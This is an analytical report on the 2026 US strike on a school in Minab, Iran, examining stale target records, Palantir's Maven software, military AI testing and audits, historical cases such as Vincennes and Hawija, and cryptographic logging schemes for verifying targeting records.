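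The UN mission found that US forces had launched an indiscriminate attack, a war crime, because they had acted recklessly. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the finding that they were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission did not find that the US set out to kill children. Anzalone writes that the mission found the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which could mean either that US forces knew the building was a school or that they meant to hit the building without knowing it was one.

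Craters and old images can show that the US failed to check a building it could easily have checked, but not what commanders knew. The best public evidence on that point is a CNN report from July, in which officials said that commanders had overridden warnings about old data. The mission's finding about the aim point is therefore stronger than its finding about recklessness, which depends more on what happened inside Central Command.

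Reuters writes that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. But Anzalone, who quotes the mission's report at length, mentions no commander, and US officials describe a fixed target with an old label. The discrepancy matters because a false tip about a person would be a different failure from an outdated record of a building. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, according to Bloomberg.

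### How the school reached the target list

The first inside account came in March, when the New York Times reported, according to Human Rights Watch's summary, that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July CNN reported that warnings had been ignored. In September Bloomberg published interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described a chain of smaller mistakes.

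According to these officials, the military's main intelligence database had for years listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The analyst who noticed changes in 2019 recorded them in a system not connected to that database. In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. The site, still listed as a Guard facility, was entered into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

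The target then went through the usual reviews. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, writes that confidence in the military label remained high at every stage. But if all the reviewers relied on the same database entry, their agreement was no further evidence that the label was correct.

The officials had good access to the inquiry's findings and were admitting a fault in their own organisation, but they may have been biased about who or what to blame. Bloomberg's officials stressed staff cuts and misplaced trust in software, while CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. Neither outlet named its sources, so some of the same people may have spoken to both.

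Two retellings of CNN's reporting differ slightly about the note that never reached the database. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes an analyst who noticed the changes and a separate tool that stored the analyst's note. Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that a surveillance tool itself detected the changes. In either version, the military held information that contradicted the target entry, but held it where the people who built the strike list would not find it.

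### Old data and an ignored warning

The wrong input is the best-supported failure. All three inside accounts give it as the cause, and the public images independently show that the target's label was out of date and therefore wrong. The two direct hits show that the coordinates were accurate.

CNN's sources also explained why nobody had corrected it. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the records of mobile threats to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left fixed sites for later, and some of those records were ten years old when the war began. This order made sense for finding launchers, but it protected civilians poorly because a building's use can change.

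It is less clear whether the system gave a warning. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which suggests that they saw no flag. But CNN's sources said that warnings existed in two target databases, the older MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS, which marked records that needed a fresh review before use. Two of the sources said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency".

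Both accounts could be true. The databases may have held a warning that Maven did not display, or Maven may have displayed it to people who had stopped paying attention to such warnings. The commanders who waived the reviews and the staff who expected an alert may also have been different people. A warning that a record is old is fairly weak evidence when many records carry one. If 500 of 1,000 entries have the same flag, a reviewer can't tell from it which one is now a school.

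The claim that there was no automatic warning is probably false. Two of CNN's sources said that the decision to override the warnings contributed directly to the strike. But there may well have been no warning that the building's purpose had changed, and that warning would have helped most.

### Trust and time

The only evidence that people trusted Maven too much comes from officials in the inquiry, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on its AI. It is not clear why those staff expected the AI to catch old data. The officials did not say how many people relied on it too heavily or give an example of anyone skipping a check because of Maven.

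Another explanation is that the reviewers trusted the database, regardless of which software displayed it. People made much the same mistake before Maven existed, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The US government said that planners had mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases that should have caught the error did not show that the embassy had moved to the targeted site.

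There is more evidence that staff were short of time. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order had left less time for the work, and CNN's sources independently described pressure from above. The New Indian Express reported that after talks with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Drawing up lists of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

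In principle, faster software leaves more time for checking. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 records needed rechecking and each took an analyst half an hour. That would be 250 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of 25. The real figures could be much higher, but the example suggests that the shortage of time was at least partly due to commanders' priorities. They could have struck fewer fixed sites on the first day, since a target such as a shore building would still have been there on the second.

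Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams removed another check. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams helped commanders make sure targets were military and drew up "no strike" lists that included schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning.

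The cuts are well documented, but it is harder to say whether they caused the strike. A review by the team had become routine but was not compulsory, and Bloomberg writes that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site. A reviewer who opened an image from 2018 would probably have noticed the play markings, but one who read only the database entry would have seen the site listed as a Guard base.

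### Was Maven at fault?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that staff often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

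Palantir's reply is fair but incomplete. If nobody asked the company to build a check for stale data, the software did what it was supposed to do. But software can meet its specification and still be badly designed for its users, particularly if it makes a ten-year-old record look as reliable as one from yesterday. No public evidence shows how the Minab entry looked on screen.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number. The additions show that Palantir considered such a check feasible, but they don't show that it was negligent to leave the check out earlier, and US courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier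 negligence. A more useful test would be to run the new software on the February 2026 target list, using only the data available then, and see whether it flags the school and how many valid targets it also flags.

Much of the argument over whether "AI" hit the school confuses different uses of software. The officials describe an error in a record that people had made years before, and nobody has produced evidence that an image-recognition model classified the building as a base. Pentagon figures in Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures measure image recognition and date from 2024, so they are little help in explaining the Minab strike.

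The software's part in choosing the site is less certain. Bloomberg writes that the site "emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean that Maven ranked it highly or that staff picked it from a list in Maven. Albergotti, whose sources blamed people rather than AI, still compares the system to a food-delivery app that suggests what the customer might like. Even if the sources are right that people made the fatal mistakes, Maven could still have moved the school up the list.

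Suppliers may not know either. The US military has used Anthropic's language models, but according to Amnesty International USA, the company's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how its AI had played a part in the strike.

### What only the records could settle

Interviews can establish that staff were in a hurry. They are much less reliable as evidence of what was on a screen months earlier, especially when the witnesses may face punishment. Records made at the time would be better, if nobody could alter them afterwards.

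| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the analyst in 2019 identify a school, or only new walls? | The original note |
| Did the database's warning reach Maven? | Logs of the data passed between them and of what users saw |
| Did Maven rank the site highly, or did staff select it? | The ranking, the software version and users' selections |
| Did any reviewer open a recent image, and for how long? | Logs of users' actions |
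| Who set the warnings aside, and for how many targets? | Approval records |
| How many other targets had equally old records? | The strike list, with the date of each entry's last review |

Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May, but the Pentagon has published neither the report nor any of these records. It has not explained the delay beyond saying that the incident is still under investigation.

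Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. CNN's sources disagreed, and one said the military knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.

Iran has since begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, as Sputnik reported on 22 November. A US judge could in theory order the government to hand over records, but the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did when Bilal Abdul Kareem sued.

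### The entry that nobody outside could check

The Minab entry listed a particular building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images had contradicted that label since at least 2018. A journalist or student with the coordinates and the label could have pointed out the error at any time in the eight years before the strike, without learning anything about US sensors or sources. But the list was secret, so nobody outside knew there was anything to check.

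Outsiders also can't tell how unusual the mistake was. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If Minab was the only wrong one, over 99.9 per cent of the entries were right. But the public learned of this error because it killed more than 150 people. A strike on an empty depot based on an equally old record would have attracted little attention, and CNN's sources said other records were just as old.

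A military can't publish its target list before a war, because the enemy would empty the sites. But aid groups or mapping volunteers could give the military a list of schools near Iranian bases, and officers could compare it with their targets in private. Iran might try to protect a barracks by calling it a school, so officers should re-examine any site that matches rather than automatically remove it from the target list. Someone at Central Command would also have to do the comparing, and the civilian-protection team, the obvious choice, had one member left.

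## Official tests, auditors and inquiries with access to secrets

Testers, cleared auditors and official investigators can read classified records. An auditor, for example, could have opened the Minab entry before the war and seen how old it was. Testers can also try a system on problems whose answers they already know. How much the public learns depends on what the force recorded and what its government agrees to release.

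### Twenty people and two thousand

Exercises are a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers place the practice targets and know where they are. But the best-known exercise result for Maven is about the number of staff needed. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. She does not cite a document for the comparison. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed current and former members of the XVIII Airborne Corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors, none of whom she names. The team also watched one exercise in the Scarlet Dragon series, which the corps used to develop the system. Probasco was studying how the army managed to build Maven, so many of her sources had helped build it.

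She writes that the corps matched the "performance" of the Iraq cell, which dealt with time-critical targets (those that may move or disappear before a slower process reaches them). She doesn't define the term, which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. It probably means speed or volume, since General Michael Kurilla, an early champion at the corps, judged the project's progress by how efficient targeting became.

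The two head counts may also cover different jobs. The 20 people worked in the corps's targeting cell, but the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which suggests that the 2,000 included support staff elsewhere. Maven has support staff too, including employees of at least 21 companies and the government analysts who maintain its models. If 300 of them had worked on an exercise, adding them to the 20 would lower the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

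Maven probably still saves a lot of labour, because it automates much that people used to do by hand. But a cell that approved the wrong targets at the same pace would have matched the Iraq cell just as well. The corps could check for such errors by comparing the targets its staff approved with where the organisers had put them, but it has not published such a comparison.

### The Air Force's planning trials

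The US Air Force has released more detail about three DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials it held in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers built tools that proposed plans, and the organisers compared the results with the work of military staff. The first trial took place in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the speeds for the first two trials, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results of the third.

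| Trial | Staff | Software | What officials said about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Time not given | About 7 times as fast | No more mistakes than staff |
| DASH-2, August | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with staff, but some plans would not work |
| DASH-3, September | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool | No hallucinations seen |

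In DASH-2, staff and software planned attacks on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff took more than five minutes per plan and the software less than a second, a 400-fold difference. In its release, the Department of War described the software as about as accurate as people. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some, for example, used the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the difference in tone between the general and the release. Both descriptions could be accurate if the staff made as many mistakes as the software, but neither included the staff's error rate.

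The release does contain one useful number. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Two of the suppliers each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, a commander would have 90 bad plans among the 300, and an officer who spent a minute on each plan would need five hours to find them. (The tool with the 70 per cent score may have come from a different supplier.)

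DASH-3 is the only one of the three with a published error rate for both the software and the people, and the software did far better. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave some of the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people who had trained mostly in air operations unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which the staff had to remember under time pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

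The organisers also compared the best of several tools with the staff's typical result, so luck could make the best tool look better than it is. If six equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and 80 per cent of every tool's plans were valid in the long run, the best of the six would score about 91 per cent on average. The Air Force has not said how many plans it scored. If 97 per cent means 32 valid plans out of 33, the tool's true rate could be as low as 84 per cent. Luck of this kind cannot explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent.

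The Air Force lists 13 steps between a problem and an order that units can carry out, and proposing courses of action is only one of them. If software did all 13, with a 3 per cent chance of an uncorrected error at each, about a third of the final plans would contain a mistake. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, though those available now are probably better.

The organisers also supplied the facts, which is a more important limit for anyone interested in the operational picture. The trial used unclassified approximations of real data, and people simulated the weather by announcing, for example, that an airfield had closed. DASH therefore tested whether software can plan well from a correct description of the battlefield. In real use, a plan that met this standard could still target a bus that had been misidentified as a launcher.

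### Why speed is published more often than error

Officials can measure speed with a clock, but measuring an error rate requires someone to define an error and an expert to judge every plan or track, which takes longer and is open to dispute. Publishing an error rate can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, while publishing a time of eight seconds reveals very little.

Speed was often the goal as well. The developers in DASH-2 had two weeks, which Claude said was too short to build in all the checks. Volume gets similar attention. CSIS says the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven, but that comparison does not show whether every target was the right one.

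Armed forces also choose which error rates to release. The Air Force published rates for both the tools and the staff after the trial in which the best tool beat the staff by 49 percentage points. For the trial in which a general admitted that some plans would not work, it released only a broad comparison and one tool's score. Two trials don't prove a pattern, but outsiders should expect armed forces to publish flattering error rates more often than embarrassing ones.

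### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. It did so after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Director approves test plans and then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether a system works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions.

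The office's record gives outsiders a rough idea of how often new systems pass an independent test. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office rated 89 of 167 systems, or 53 per cent, as operationally effective over the previous nine years. In the 2025 fiscal year it rated four of 11 as effective, four as partly effective and three as not effective, but 11 systems are too few to show a decline. In 10 of that year's 28 system evaluations, the office could not make at least one of its main judgements because early tests had not produced enough data.

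These figures don't apply directly to Maven, which is software that developers keep changing. But they are a good reason not to assume that a system works just because an armed force has bought it and likes it.

The annual report has chapters on several older command systems, including the Global Command and Control System, but none on Maven. The office may have examined Maven in classified work. Maven was also developed outside the process that the office normally oversees. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had added it to major programmes already in service, and had no standard way to test AI.

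The usual testing method suits aircraft better than learning systems. Engineers first test whether the design meets its specifications, then crews test whether it can do its job, and the design changes little after that. A recognition model may change every few months, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

When the office discusses AI in general, it mostly describes what it lacks. It writes that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems will require more people who can analyse data and integrate software. It also wants better tools on test ranges for reconstructing ground truth, and diagnostics that developers build into software. In the same year it sent Congress a report on how to test whether AI systems can survive attack, and two on the Joint Fires Network, a project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. The annual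 report gives only the titles of these three reports.

Even the chapters on tested systems leave out a lot. The missile defence chapter lists successes, such as a radar that tracked a ballistic missile and reported it to the command network, but DOT&E refers readers to a classified report for more information and recommendations.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and estimated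 that the changes would save $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects of the cuts. The office had rebuilt to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, but the group responsible for land warfare had only five, down from 19 before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to central test data for about two months because the order had stopped the work of the contractor that held the data. They also lost some of the secure rooms for reading classified files, so staff who still had clearance found it harder to read them.

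The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had merged with others or ended. The growth of fast-track programmes is more worrying for software. Only 15 of about 110 were under the office's oversight in February 2026, and staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid realistic tests.

Most of this evidence comes from the office's employees, who had seen colleagues lose their jobs and had reason to describe the damage strongly. GAO does not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, but one would be hard to find so soon, particularly if fewer people are looking. Congress had also asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 budget, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its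 own oversight* (2026).

### Twenty-five years of reports disappear

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, ended easy public access to its findings by putting 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card. The official reason, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses.

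The danger is real because one report may mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain and another that a base depends on that radar, and software can now connect the two in seconds. But the withdrawal could do little to protect facts that had been public for up to 25 years and that any serious adversary had surely copied. It was also incomplete. POGO, a watchdog group that published its own copies, found on 17 August that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone with the direct links.

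The argument is stronger for future reports, where the Pentagon could still leave out the most sensitive details. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress point out that if the office restricts a report, the law already requires it to also give Congress an unclassified version that anyone may circulate (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds that the office must by law publish its annual reports online.

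Earlier in 2026, Pentagon officials had also blocked the public version of GAO's yearly audit of the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years. They labelled it "Controlled Unclassified Information" rather than classifying it. An auditor may have full access and finish on time, yet the public may still learn nothing, because the audited department decides what is safe to publish.

### An audit of the 1991 air campaign

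GAO's study of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq shows what auditors can do with a force's raw data and how long it can take. The war ended in February 1991, and GAO issued a classified report and a short public summary in July 1996. At Congressman John Dingell's request, the Pentagon then reviewed the classified report and decided that about 85 per cent of what it had classified could be made public. GAO published the declassified version in June 1997 as *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign*.

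The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had all reported that 80 per cent of the bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO compared each reported hit with cockpit video, written remarks and other records. Some hits had no video to support them, and in other cases the remarks contradicted the claim. GAO estimated that the rate was between 41 and 60 per cent, which it still considered highly effective.

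The 98 per cent success rate claimed for Tomahawk missiles referred to launches and did not reflect how well the missiles worked. Manufacturers had advertised "one target, one bomb" for laser-guided weapons, but each target the coalition destroyed had received, on average, 11 tons of guided bombs, equal to eleven 2,000-pound bombs, and 44 tons of unguided ones.

GAO's most relevant finding for an operational picture is that the wartime list of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical sites was incomplete. Wartime assessments credited the bombing with destroying 16 of the 21 listed sites, or 76 per cent. The omissions became clear after the war, when UN inspectors could visit Iraq. By 1996 the CIA counted 34 sites with suspected links to chemical weapons alone, so at least 13 had not been on the list, or had been on it under another heading. Inspectors eventually found evidence that chemical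 or biological weapons had been present during the campaign at only three places. One of them, Khamisiyah, was not among the 21.

A review of the bombing records could have corrected the 16 but not the 21. Nobody could measure how complete the target list was until inspectors had searched the country on foot, and few wars end in a way that allows such a search.

In 1993 the Pentagon cited the success of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in Iraq when it decided what to buy next. The audit that corrected those claims did not come out until nearly three years later, and most of its details nearly four. GAO's 1992 audit of Patriot was much quicker but covered a single system. Even after five years, GAO could not confirm or refute some of the main claims with the best available data, according to its summary of the 1997 report.

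The redactions are easier to defend than the delay, because they removed 15 per cent of the text and left the main findings intact. The other 85 per cent had been secret for a year and might have stayed secret for much longer if Dingell had not asked.

### What recent auditors have looked at

Nobody has published a comparable audit of a military AI system. GAO's recent work on connected command networks, including the Army's NGC2, deals mainly with goals, schedules and costs. The Pentagon inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven examined how officials monitored its contracts, not how often the system's detections were right.

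In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes to weapon-testing policy, such as bringing in testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds with users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO. By August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13, according to Senator Warren's office.

These audits are useful, and they reflect auditors' normal work of comparing an agency's conduct with its own rules and plans. An auditor can readily establish that a programme is late, but to show that its tracks are wrong, the auditor needs records of both the tracks and the ground truth, and people who can interpret them. The 1997 report had such records because aircraft had filmed their own bombs.

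### The tapes from Vincennes

Recorded data can also show whether a disaster began with an error by the computer or by the people reading its screen. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Hours later, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrongly told reporters that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and flying outside the commercial air corridor. He was relying on reports from the ship.

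The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar tracks and what operators did at their consoles. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's accounts. The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and was above 12,000 feet shortly before the missiles hit it. Crew members in the ship's control room had been calling out a lower altitude and saying that the plane was descending. Data from the frigate Sides, which had its own radar, agreed with the tapes.

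The investigators could therefore establish that Aegis had the airliner's altitude right and that the crew had it wrong. No outsider could have established this from wreckage, flight schedules or interviews. The airline's records could show that the aircraft should have been climbing, but not what number was on an operator's screen. Interviews would have been misleading, since several crew members sincerely remembered a descent.

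This does not entirely clear the system. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to watch a number on a small screen and remember what it had been a few seconds earlier. Crowe himself recommended work on the displays. Aegis would have received full marks on a test that scored only the tracks, but a correct track is of limited use if a frightened person can easily misread it.

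The Pentagon published the report, with parts blacked out, on 19 August 1988, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. It had still not published its Minab inquiry by early December 2026, more than nine months after that strike. The Pentagon probably moved quickly in 1988 partly because the tapes protected the reputation of an expensive new system.

The inquiry was not independent, because Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for US forces in the Gulf. In 1988 the government said that Vincennes had been in international waters. In 1992, after journalists had investigated, Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The navy presumably knew the ship's position at the time. The official account was therefore reliable about the airliner's altitude, where the data were plain and the answer suited the navy, but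 misleading about the ship's position, which embarrassed the government.

### What the Dutch could not see at Hawija

An independent inquiry can also have too little access. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside made the blast far larger than the planners had expected, and it wrecked the surrounding district. The lowest estimates put the death toll at about 70, many of them civilians.

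As a safeguard for such strikes, a Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters could refuse any target, a power known as the red card. But the intelligence on the factory was largely American, and the Dutch had little means of checking it. An officer in that position can notice that a file is incomplete or breaks the rules, but may have no way to tell if it wrongly describes who lives nearby.

A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025. It could question Dutch officials and read Dutch files, and it criticised the Netherlands for depending so heavily on American information. It could not examine the American intelligence behind the target, so nearly ten years after the strike it still could not fully reconstruct why the coalition had judged the risk to civilians acceptable. Its access to Dutch records was also incomplete, as later in 2025 the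 defence ministry found video footage it had believed lost.

The same problem could arise whenever allies share an operational picture. Maven can hide data from users based on their role or clearance, which Probasco says helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. An allied officer may then see the same track as an American colleague but not the reports behind it. In that case, the allied officer's agreement that the track is a launcher adds little. If a parliament asked that officer to vouch for the target, the answer would be honest but based on the symbol on the screen rather than the underlying reports.

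### The case for internal testing

Officials have sensible reasons to rely on their own tests. Military testers know the tactics and already have the clearances, and they can repeat a test the next day. The XVIII Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles, each with an exercise in which soldiers could tell developers directly what had gone wrong. An annual report from Washington would often describe faults the developers had fixed months before. Showing the results to outsiders also increases the risk of a leak.

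This argument is strong on finding and fixing faults, but weaker as a reason for Congress or the public to believe a force's claim that a system works, because the people who run the tests usually also want the programme to continue. The Air Force had data on the F-117, and GAO drew largely on military records when it assessed the aircraft. The difference was that GAO's auditors had no reason to count doubtful hits.

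The test office is a compromise between the two, since it is part of the Pentagon but also reports directly to Congress. The law protects the office's right to an opinion, but in 2025 the defence secretary, whose programmes it judges, removed most of its staff with one memo. The office also plans to use more data from contractors' own tests to avoid duplication, which will save time but make its findings somewhat less independent of the companies it is checking.

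A small independent test could give Congress much of the benefit of a large one. A GAO team with clearance could attend an exercise, pick 49 tracks at random from everything on the screens, and compare them with what the organisers had put on the ground. If all 49 were right, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence that more than 94 per cent of the exercise's tracks were correct, and could publish that finding without revealing any positions. A second sample, drawn from the organisers' list of real objects, would test whether the picture on the screens was complete. The team would need a full copy of that picture at each moment, and some assurance that nobody had altered it.

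## Logs, supplier monitoring and cryptographic proofs

An armed force can keep a record secret and still show that nobody has altered it. To do this, it needs a hash function, which is standard software that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the file contains a single word or an hour of video. If someone changes one letter of the file, the code is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long file from its code, or to make two files with the same code.

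An armed force can run a secret file through a hash function and publish the resulting short code, which is called a cryptographic commitment. If it opens the file five years later, anyone can run the function again and compare the codes to check that the file hasn't changed. The method costs little and is well tested. Web browsers rely on public logs built on such commitments to expose fraudulent website certificates. But no armed force has publicly said that it lodges commitments for a targeting system with an outside body.

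### The glass box

The best-known military proposal, Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), is designed for a treaty that would ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. The two kinds can look identical and may differ only in one software setting. Armed forces would not let inspectors read that software, and even if they did, they could install a different version the next day. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards.

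The operator's console would record what was on the screen, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A device of open design, the "glass box", would store only the record's hash and the time of the order to fire. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the console's code over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the order, the order can't have caused the shot.

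Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hash codes on visits. Later they could ask for the record of a particular attack, hash it themselves and check the result against the code they collected. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that inspectors could pick attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a person. They would request records only after the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

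Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-control attacks. That may be true of drones, but it is a less safe assumption for command systems. Patriot batteries had no built-in recorders in 1991, and in 2025 the US Army's NGC2 prototype did not log its users' actions.

The glass box remains a proposal. Its inventors called it a conceptual sketch, and 11 years later Altmann wrote that it still needed development, simulations and a systematic study of how a state might cheat.

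It would also need a different test for decision-support systems. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge each target without relying on "machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Few strikes that staff plan in Maven could meet that standard. The useful part of the record would be what the approver saw before approving the strike, and for how long.

### From a target file to a single code

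For a system like Maven, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The software makes a record of each input, output and approval as it arises. An input might be a sensor report with its date, an output a track or recommended target with the software version, and an approval the officer's identity, the time and a copy of the screen.
2. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result.
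3. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code remains. A million records take 20 rounds.
4. At a fixed time each day, the force sends that one code to an outside body, such as an audit office or a court.
5. Months later, cleared auditors choose records at random. The force opens those records and supplies the 20 other hashes that connect each one to the day's code. The auditors repeat the calculation.

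The random number matters because without it a thief could guess short records. For example, coordinates to the nearest 10 metres in a square 100 kilometres wide have only 100 million possible values, and a laptop could hash all of them within minutes and see which one matched. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole their codes would get only "strings of gibberish", which is right for video but not for records this short.

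A single daily code also hides how many records it covers. The glass boxes would instead give the treaty organisation a separate code and time for each attack, so a leak would reveal how often a state had attacked and when.

### Opening sixty records

Suppose that someone alters 5 per cent of the records after the force has lodged the code. An altered record can't pass the check, so the only question is whether the auditors happen to pick one. The chance that 60 random records are all intact is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6 per cent:

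1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

If 5 per cent of the records have been altered, auditors who open 60 of them have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered record. This holds whether the force has 10,000 records or 10 million, provided that it can't predict which ones the auditors will choose.

Random sampling is less likely to catch rarer tampering. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the records, a sample of 60 has only a 45 per cent chance of including an altered one, and auditors need to sample 299 for a 95 per cent chance. If a force has rewritten one embarrassing record out of 10,000, a sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. Auditors therefore also need the right to choose specific records to inspect, such as all those about one school in Minab.

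### Records that nobody made

A force could also leave a record out before it calculates the day's code. The other records would still match, and auditors could open them all without finding anything wrong. Numbering the records in sequence would expose a later deletion, but not a target that an officer passed on by telephone, because the system never had a record of it.

To find omissions, auditors have to start from the strikes and check that each has a record. They could pick 60 strikes at random from an air base's munitions log, or from craters and casualty reports, and ask for the target file behind each. If 5 per cent of all strikes had no file, they would probably find at least one strike without a file in the sample. The glass box on the weapon serves the same purpose, because a shot without a matching code from a console points to a missing record.

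Outsiders can detect a missing log entry only if the event left a trace somewhere else. If staff rejected a recommendation to strike and the force left the rejection out of the log, there would be no crater to reveal the omission. A log could therefore include every strike and still be an unreliable record of how often staff rejected recommendations.

A hash does not reveal that somebody falsified a record before the software hashed it. Submitting a hash every hour instead of every day would leave less time to falsify records before they are hashed.

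### Proofs about secret data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, so the auditors would not need to open the records.

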